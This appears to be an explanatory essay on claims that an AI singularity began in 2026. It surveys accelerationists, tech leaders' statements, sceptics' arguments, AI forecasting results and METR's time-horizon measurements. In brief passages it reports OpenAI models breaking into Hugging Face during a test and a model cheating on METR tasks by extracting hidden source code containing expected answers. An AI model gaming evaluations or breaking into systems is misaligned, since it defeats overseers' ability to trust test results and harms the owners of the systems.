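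If growth is only a means to survival, people have to ask whether faster growth makes survival more or less likely. The answer depends on the dangers of particular technologies.

### What competition selects for

Under Fisher's theorem, which the founders use to defend free markets, natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate proportional to the inherited variation in fitness. Suppose that half of an industry belongs to companies that grow by 10 percent a year and half to companies that grow by 2 percent. Average growth is 6 percent, and it rises by about 0.16 percentage points a year at first as the faster companies gain ground. Once those companies hold 90 percent of the industry, the average rises by only about 0.06 points a year.

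So selection uses up the variety it depends on. Once one company has won a market, fewer alternatives are tried, and the founders' own argument could then support breaking that company up. Fitness in the example also means only growth. A company can grow because it makes better medicines, because its products are addictive, or because other people bear the harm from its pollution.

Andreessen's argument addresses part of this problem. Customers who can judge a product and go elsewhere will usually abandon one that harms them, so competition selects for their welfare. Competition works less well when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that commercial incentives can make AI's risks worse. Karpf adds that regulation shapes what markets reward. For example, a law that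 makes developers pay for the damage their systems cause changes which companies grow but leaves them free to try different methods.

The founders' best answer is that regulators make mistakes too, and that a bad rule binds every company at once, while a bad product harms mainly the company's own customers. This is a strong reason to keep officials from choosing which technologies succeed, but the argument assumes that failures stay small. Evolution continues despite countless failures because other organisms survive them, whereas an AI accident that harmed everyone would leave no unaffected competitors to learn from it. The founders also regard standing still as a "recipe for catastrophic failure", so both sides are comparing risks.

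### From Twitter to Washington

E/acc reached investors quickly. Andreessen joined its discussions on Twitter and put "e/acc" in his profile, according to DT Next's *The Automation Race*. Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was another early supporter. In an informal Twitter poll at the time, the movement's followers split about evenly between left and right. Andreessen later switched his support to the Republicans, partly because he thought the Democratic government was trying to dictate terms to Silicon Valley.

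The alliance has had mixed results. About 15 months after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Anton Leicht wrote in *Failing the Future* that accelerationists were "losing ground" in Washington. Their super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on election campaigns, were meant to frighten politicians but had provoked defiance.

By then few people were still using the name. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 forum post, describes e/acc as "for the most part, dead". It argues that enthusiasm for AI no longer set anyone apart once everyone agreed that AI mattered, while worries about jobs made optimism harder to sustain. A commenter suggests that the movement faded because it had got the lightly regulated industry it wanted. These are two observers' impressions, and Verdon remains active. In April 2026 a16z posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, in which he debated Vitalik Buterin,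 the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who favours a more selective kind of acceleration.

The movement's political allies were more visible than its founders when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. Trump rejected any significant slowdown because he feared losing the lead over China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, told the leading companies that if they thought superintelligence was dangerous, they could simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called their plan to coordinate "a cartel by any other name", as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. These objections concern rivalry, competition and motives, and none of them uses the movement's argument from thermodynamics.

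*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) draws on more than 10,000 tweets to identify who was attacking advocates of AI safety in September. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, a16z or industry-backed political groups, including the super PAC Leading the Future. Others belonged to commentators with no known ties to the industry. The attacks rose sharply after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning on September 8. Johnston suspects a coordinated campaign, but the surge could also have come from people who already opposed regulation and reacted separately to the news.

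## Technology leaders who say it has begun

As e/acc faded in 2026, several leaders of large technology companies said the singularity had begun or was close. They meant different things by the word, and some expect serious danger as well as great benefits.

### The announcements

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said in January that "we have entered the singularity", as Kahn reports. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces similar remarks by Musk back to 2017.

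In March Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had effectively arrived. Shivam counts this among the year's declarations of the singularity, but AGI is a separate milestone. Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying on May 20 that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He described recent progress in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as a dress rehearsal. He was saying the singularity was near, and Marcus, who rejects the other claims, calls this one "safer".

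On July 22 Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. He was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Three days later a podcast released an interview in which Sam Altman said much the same. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) takes him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but quotes him saying only that he was living in "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been met. A month earlier, Altman had given March 2028 as the date by which AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research.

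Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, used "singularity" in a more modest sense in their August 19 letter to investors. Stripe (2026) wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", so the date was a planning assumption. The company distanced itself from "millenarian forecasts" and said it had simply seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a jump in the number of new firms. It also said nobody could know in detail how AI would change the world.

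Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the year's fullest explanation in an October 17 lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, reproduced in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as a period when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He cited AI systems that had proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, helped researchers design viruses from scratch, and operated laboratory equipment remotely.

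Clark starts from a decline in research productivity over about fifty years, during which most countries have employed more and more researchers while new ideas have become harder to find. A human expert takes decades to train, but a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes the loop he expects, in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these improvements allow people to build better AI.

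Clark's examples show that AI can do important parts of research, but not that science as a whole has sped up, which he expects to happen "in the coming years". His claim that the singularity has begun is therefore partly a forecast. He also quotes Vinge in support, but his own definition, unlike Vinge's, does not require superhuman minds.

Musk made the strongest claim on November 22, when he said that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

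LeCun's example is a physical skill, whereas superintelligence concerns intellectual work. But even a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be evidence about only one intellectual field, and in this case a human mathematician shared the work.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman had set out his view a year before the podcast in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Takeoff is the stage at which AI starts to improve very quickly. He wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, and that so far it had been much less strange than one might expect.

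Altman's main point in the essay is that people adapt to each new ability and soon treat it as routine, so no single day feels like a turning point. "The singularity happens bit by bit", he wrote in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, and the small changes add up to something big over a few decades. He also described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which existing AI tools help people build better ones. He distinguished this from an AI system that rewrites its own code without human help. The process he described meets the broad definition of RSI but not the strict one.

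According to Xony's *Sam Altman on Singularity*, Altman thought that systems able to discover novel insights might arrive by 2026 and robots able to do real-world tasks by 2027. He also thought the 2030s would be wildly different from any earlier time.

The first of these expectations has come true, at least in mathematics. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades, and mathematicians checked the result. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, though Kahn notes that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. Altman deserves some credit for expecting this. When his essay appeared, Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, called it typical of Altman to hype AGI while playing down its arrival.

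Altman's forecast about robots for 2027 could still come true, but it will be harder to judge. Robots have done real-world tasks in factories for decades, so whether it comes true depends on which tasks he meant.

Other readers objected more to Altman's tone than to the dates he gave. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi, an AI blogger, thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but complained that he was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. A gradual change can still end badly, and people who adapt to each step may be slow to notice that they have lost control.

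### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a similar view in more detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (unrelated to the book chapter on Kurzweil with the same title). He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

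He then considers how fast such a system would change the world and rejects two extreme answers. One is that it would solve every problem within seconds or days, which he calls "the Singularity". The other is that data and social obstacles limit progress so tightly that greater intelligence would add very little.

To find an answer between these, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to something is the extra output from one more unit of it. For instance, an air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposes that people likewise ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and over what period.

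He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. The first is the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow and animals age. The second is missing data. Particle physicists already have plenty of clever theories, but too few experimental results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that more intelligence would improve predictions only slightly. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Finally, physical laws make some things impossible, such as travelling faster than light.

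These limits slow a single project more than science as a whole. If a discovery requires five experiments in sequence, each lasting six months, it will take at least two and a half years however intelligent the researchers are, but a million AI researchers could pursue hundreds of other discoveries in the meantime. This is why Amodei can take seriously 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, yet strongly doubt that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year.

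His forecast for biology is more moderate. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He argues that a small number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR gene editing for about 25 years before anyone saw how to use it. This is reasonable evidence that more talent would help, although missed opportunities are much easier to recognise afterwards.

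Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some of the limits over time. For example, AI might design laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or help build a larger particle accelerator. He also thinks AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei gives no reason why AI should stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. The objection is persuasive for fields such as mathematics, where progress depends mostly on ideas. It matters less where researchers have to wait for experiments, because a smarter system would have to wait too.

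### Routine change or an unmistakable break

Good's intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's merger of people with machines would both be hard to miss. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Kurzweil's "unmistakable break" with Altman's transition, which starts while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Altman also expects a merger but writes that it "happens slowly". The contrast is fair, though Kurzweil also expects the merger to take years.

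Altman's version makes it very hard to say when the singularity starts. He describes progress as exponential, and an exponential curve has the same growth rate at every point, so nothing on the curve marks a beginning. Altman could therefore say in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, and in July 2026 that "this is the moment", without contradicting himself. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, anyone who accepts this view could treat each new ability as further evidence that the singularity has come.

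Altman's use of the phrase "event horizon" is harder to defend. He says that people have already passed the point where prediction is supposed to fail, and then makes predictions for 2026, 2027 and the 2030s. Clark also called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and then forecast the effects of AI on science. Both men are describing accelerating change rather than a point where prediction fails.

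Clark, a founder of Anthropic, says the singularity has begun, and he means something close to the faster science that his co-founder Amodei expects. Amodei rejects only the idea of a singularity that transforms everything within seconds or days.

### Vague claims and commercial motives

Marcus complains that none of the chief executives has defined the singularity, so he tries several definitions himself. He argues that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch AI off, and that people have not merged with computers. Another definition requires a machine that surpasses every expert. Marcus lists ten tasks that AGI should be able to do and says existing AI can do at most two.

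His complaint is justified for Musk's posts and Altman's podcast remark. Stripe and Clark did explain what they meant, but their definitions require so much less than Good's or Vinge's that they could cover events few people would call a singularity. For example, a change in tax law or a fashion for self-employment could cause an unusual rise in new companies.

Some critics, by contrast, define a singularity too strictly. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a true singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. Good's argument didn't require either, since even a docile machine could set off an intelligence explosion while pursuing goals that people had given it.

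The speakers also have money at stake. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes Altman as "hardly a disinterested observer", and Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of his statements read like "hustles" or "pitches". Stripe announced its largest acquisition in the same letter and told shareholders that staying private was a growing advantage in the singularity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this to mean Stripe would not go public soon. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, about a month after Clark's lecture, and rose 17 percent above their offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

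The announcements are weak evidence by themselves, because the speakers have a commercial motive to make them whether or not they are true. That motive doesn't make the claims false, and it doesn't fully explain what technology leaders say. Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on and gains as much as any from excitement about AI, yet he dismissed the term.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people might not be able to tell when the singularity begins. He compared it to crossing the event horizon of a black hole, when, as The Week quotes him, "everything still seems the same as before" to the traveller. So Altman could still be right even though ordinary life continues.

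Bostrom's comparison doesn't prove Altman right either. If nobody inside the transition can feel it, Altman's sense that "this is the moment" is no evidence that it has begun. A traveller who knew the black hole's mass could calculate where the horizon was. People would need a similar measurement for AI, such as how much AI research the systems do unaided. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He says existing systems can't keep learning from experience, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

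### What would show them to be wrong

Musk's remarks of January and July are too vague to test. The other claims can be tested, though some would take years to disprove. The table gives one possible test for each.

| Claim | Observation that would make it false |
|---|---|
| Musk, November: superintelligence has arrived | Human experts still outperform the best AI in many intellectual fields |
| Hassabis: the singularity is near | AI abilities level off for a decade or more |
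| Altman: a gradual transition has begun, and AI is helping to build better AI | Researchers who use AI improve their models no faster than those who don't |
| Stripe: long-run economic trends changed around January 2026 | The creation of new firms returns to its earlier trend within a few years |
| Clark: AI has begun to speed up science as a whole | By the early 2030s, major discoveries outside mathematics and software come no faster than before 2026 |
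| Amodei: powerful AI will bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years | Ten years after powerful AI arrives, biology has advanced by much less than 50 years at the old rate |

Amodei's forecast can't be proved wrong until powerful AI exists, and people may disagree about when that happens. Clark has given earlier dates that will be easier to check. In a lecture at Oxford, summarised in daily.dev's *Import AI 458*, he predicted AI discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027 and recursive self-improvement by 2028.

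## Why sceptics expect ordinary technological change

Both of Clark's forecasts could come true without quickly changing most people's lives, if Sayash Kapoor and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan are right about how technology spreads. Their April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", is probably the best-known alternative to the idea of a coming singularity. Other sceptics doubt the technology itself. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus argue that AI still lacks basic abilities, while the AI researcher François Chollet and the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that the intelligence explosion Good described is possible.

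### Fast invention, slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI, which they call a "normal" technology, to electricity and expect it to have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a long chain of causes connects a better AI model to a changed society, and much of that chain lies outside the laboratory.

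Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides technological change into four stages. First, researchers improve methods, such as language models. Companies then turn these into products, such as coding agents. Early users learn what the products are good for. Finally, organisations, working habits and laws change to take full advantage of them. He expects this last stage to take decades and says it hasn't really started, even in software engineering.

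His main example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through gears and belts, so certain machines had to stand close to it even if that didn't suit the flow of work. According to History News Network, productivity barely improved when owners first replaced the engine with an electric dynamo. The large gains came after they gave each worker a small motor, moved production onto a single floor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Workers then made more decisions, so they needed more training and different contracts.

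The comparison comes from the economist Paul David, who used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. An online summary of his paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, says electricity drove about 5 percent of factory machinery in 1899 and did not drive half until about 1920, some forty years after the first power stations. Better motors alone would not have been enough to make owners switch. In a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, David explains that replacing steam-era plants that still worked was unprofitable.

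Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis much. They also point out that technical progress has been easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the AI of 2026 with what they call eerie accuracy, but his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted about ten years ago that radiologists would practically disappear within five years, but their numbers have grown since then.

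One reply is that AI may help people reorganise their work, whereas a dynamo couldn't redesign the factory, so adoption could be faster this time. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI will spread slowly in some places but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its impact. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do, even if the process takes decades.

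A more serious problem is that an AI company can use AI to build better AI without waiting for society to adapt. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement (RSI), and conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling RSI "achievable in the lab". He added that a company could use the term for a program that only tries many small design changes and keeps the ones that work, which is far less than replacing the world's AI researchers.

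He still denies that RSI would lead automatically to superintelligence or to rapid economic change. New medicines, for instance, often need clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people, and a better computer program wouldn't by itself remove that need. The authors have changed their view of how close RSI is, but not their claim that its social effects would be slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about risk has held up less well. They write that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in a test that did not depend on customers adopting anything. Marcus argues that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in. His argument supports their view that people can control AI from outside, but it also means that precautions have to start in the laboratory.

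### Forecasting as a test case

The original essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Others can check both predictions. They rest on the view that people already perform many tasks about as well as the role of chance permits, so even a much more capable machine would have little room to do better.

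AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) is by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. On September 5 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, and other AIs came second and fifth.

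These results show that AI can match the best forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that it would not clearly beat them. A tournament of about fifty questions also involves a lot of luck. One company's AI came third in the spring and had fallen to fortieth partway through the summer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In November Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that experts thought it was still behind them on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

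Whether AI can far surpass people depends on how close people already are to the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best AI scores about 30, professional forecasters 35 and the best human team 40 to 50. The author guesses from past advances, including the progress of chess computers, that AI might level off at 56, 65 or 85.

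Even a score of 85 would be less impressive than it sounds. If a prediction market gave an event a 50 percent chance and the event then happened, an AI with that score would, by the author's estimate, have given it 62 percent on average. The AI would be far better than any person but still uncertain about most things, so the two sides might disagree about whether its advantage was meaningful.

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves. An AI that persuaded people better than experts would refute the prediction only if it also got them to act against their own interests.

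### Physical skill and learning from experience

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now works at AMI Labs, thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence. The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI* describes how he defended this view in a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. This works because the vocabulary is finite, so the model can give every token a probability. But a video can continue in endlessly many ways, so no model can list them all. LeCun therefore wants machines to learn more abstract descriptions of the world, so that they can predict that a cup will fall without predicting every pixel.

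LeCun also compares models with children. A large model trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly the same amount of data, mostly through the eyes, but that children learn the basics of gravity within months. Because the two totals are similar, the comparison is better evidence that text is a poor way to learn physics than that machines need more data than people for everything.

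Brown replied that simple rules can produce complex abilities, as evolution shows, and that models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems they had never seen. In May 2026 LeCun said that current models weren't intelligent, because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). Brown's case has since grown stronger, because AI has helped to solve open mathematical problems, whose answers nobody could have put in the training data. LeCun can still say that the models were trained heavily on mathematics, but it is no longer plausible that they only repeat their training data.

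One of his older predictions failed. On a podcast in 2022, he said that no language model could learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Just over a year later, models were answering such questions correctly.

LeCun's reply to Musk in November focused on what machines can do rather than what questions they can answer. In addition to the point about driving, he said that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Other users objected that a 17-year-old brings 17 years of experience to the first driving lesson. This is true, but it partly concedes his point, since the machine has no such background. Another user pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's standard is strict,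 since a car can be useful without coping with all conditions.

His claim about robots still stands, but an intelligence explosion could start in software alone.

AI's inability to keep learning matters more for an intelligence explosion, because research takes months and depends on remembering what failed. Bostrom compares AI to a recruit who is always on the first day of the job, and Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May that they could not yet learn from experience. Narayanan suggests that when people sleep on a problem, they improve the way they picture it and become better able to solve it. He found that researchers working on continual learning mostly try to stop models from forgetting old skills and give little attention to this kind of improvement.

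Developers can partly make up for this forgetting by giving a model notes from its earlier work and by training new versions often. Forgetting also has an advantage, because forecasting companies can wipe an AI's memory and test it repeatedly on the same past events, which Hindustan Times notes is impossible with a human forecaster.

### Reliability

Marcus argues that impressive results have not made AI dependable enough to replace workers. He points to the "Klarna effect", in which employers boast that AI let them cut staff, then later quietly hire again. This is only indirect evidence, though, because companies hire for many reasons.

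Narayanan's research group measured reliability by whether an agent gives consistent results, handles small changes, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can repair. The group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply during that time, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

Two AI agents can have the same accuracy score but differ in reliability. One might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company could give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. The other might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task. If a job needed ten such tasks in a row, the second agent would finish it without an error less than 3 percent of the time.

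Repeated attempts can solve much of this problem when results are easy to check accurately. If the second agent's failures are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 97 percent of the time, and a good checker will identify a successful one. Programmers can run tests on code, and software can check a formal proof. No such test exists for a legal strategy or a decision about which research to pursue. Unreliability is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI will soon run whole companies than to doubt its progress in mathematics.

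### Can intelligence run away?

In his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings, because a brain works together with a body, senses and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Most of what people can do comes from the language, books and tools that earlier generations left them. He concludes that a single better brain or machine would not set off an intelligence explosion, because it takes a whole civilization to produce the next advance. He adds that science already improves its own tools, but has needed exponentially more researchers and money to keep progress roughly steady.

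Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Chollet the same year that surroundings can't explain everything, since human brains evolved on the savannah and later designed Moon rockets, while chimpanzees did not. Language models have weakened Chollet's argument further because they start with much of what civilization has written down, and thousands of copies can work together. His argument still applies where new knowledge requires experiments, since those copies would need laboratories.

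Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the idea that AI is catching up with people. The Week quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI greatly surpasses people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. They think people imagine that AI is approaching a human mind because it talks like a person.

That intelligence can't be measured on a single scale is a good objection to Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived, because he didn't say what the AI was better at. But I. J. Good's argument doesn't need a single scale, since an AI that excelled only at AI research could still begin a cycle of AIs designing better AIs.

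The most systematic critique, Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary growth would require strong evidence. He expects slower growth because good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and hardware eventually meets physical limits. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear improvements in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. He concludes that the best-known philosophical arguments for the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't overcome these doubts.

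The best reply is that better AI also adds researchers, whose ability could grow faster than the problems get harder. Nothing in 2025 or 2026 has refuted Thorstad, because rapid progress paid for by rapidly rising spending is compatible with his view. But the claim he disputes, that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, is much bolder than what Clark or Amodei expects. Science could go ten times faster for a decade and transform medicine without that happening.

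### What would change their minds

Marcus has made the most precise commitment, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The ten tasks on Marcus's list, of which he thinks AI can do at most two, come from this bet. They include reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, that would show he had underestimated AI, but would not by itself show that a singularity had begun.

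Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting should be settled first. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten predicted a good indication within a year and a decisive one within two. Narayanan and Kapoor are also testing whether AI can do open-ended research. They give agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published, and those researchers judge the result. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 report, based on two case studies, that agents can't yet do such work. If agents succeeded, that would count against the pair's doubts about AI's creativity, but they would still expect society to adapt slowly. AI would have to transform whole industries within a few years to refute that expectation. In 2025 they predicted that the world would be much the same in 2027.

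Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. He could accept this test of AGI without expecting an intelligence explosion.

LeCun's position is harder to test. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), a French news report, quotes him saying in September that "just scaling" language models would never produce human-level intelligence. If a company reached that level by combining a language model with other methods, he could still claim to have been right. A robot that matched an untrained eight-year-old would resolve his complaint about physical skill, but he hasn't said that it would change his mind about language models.

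## How fast AI is improving and what forecasters conclude

Accelerationists and sceptics both cite measurements of AI progress, and the one they argue about most comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

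### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed human experts on software and research tasks, which ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

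P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and b controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a 12-hour horizon would have a success rate of at least 80 percent only on tasks of up to three hours.

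The table gives METR's estimates for leading models. All but the last come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
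| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

This growth is faster when measured from a later starting point. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. The doubling time is 3.4 months counting from o1 and three months counting from GPT-5. METR found the same pattern in January when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks (METR, 2026). The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 13 hours in two years at the slowest of these rates and to nearly 300 hours at the fastest.

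Starting the trend later gives a more current estimate of the doubling time, but it relies on fewer models, and the newest ones are the hardest to measure. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months if the true value was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66 hours.

The interval is so wide because the model fails too few tasks for METR to pinpoint the task length at which the success rate drops to one half. The longest tasks in the original collection took people about 16 hours, and the best models now complete many of them. METR therefore warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

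Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested the same way.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in these times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible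 bias that remains untested.

METR published a new version of the chart on November 20, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new chart includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

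### A broader index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI at the same time. This allows Epoch to compare AIs that took different tests, and to extend the scale once the best AIs have mastered the older tests.

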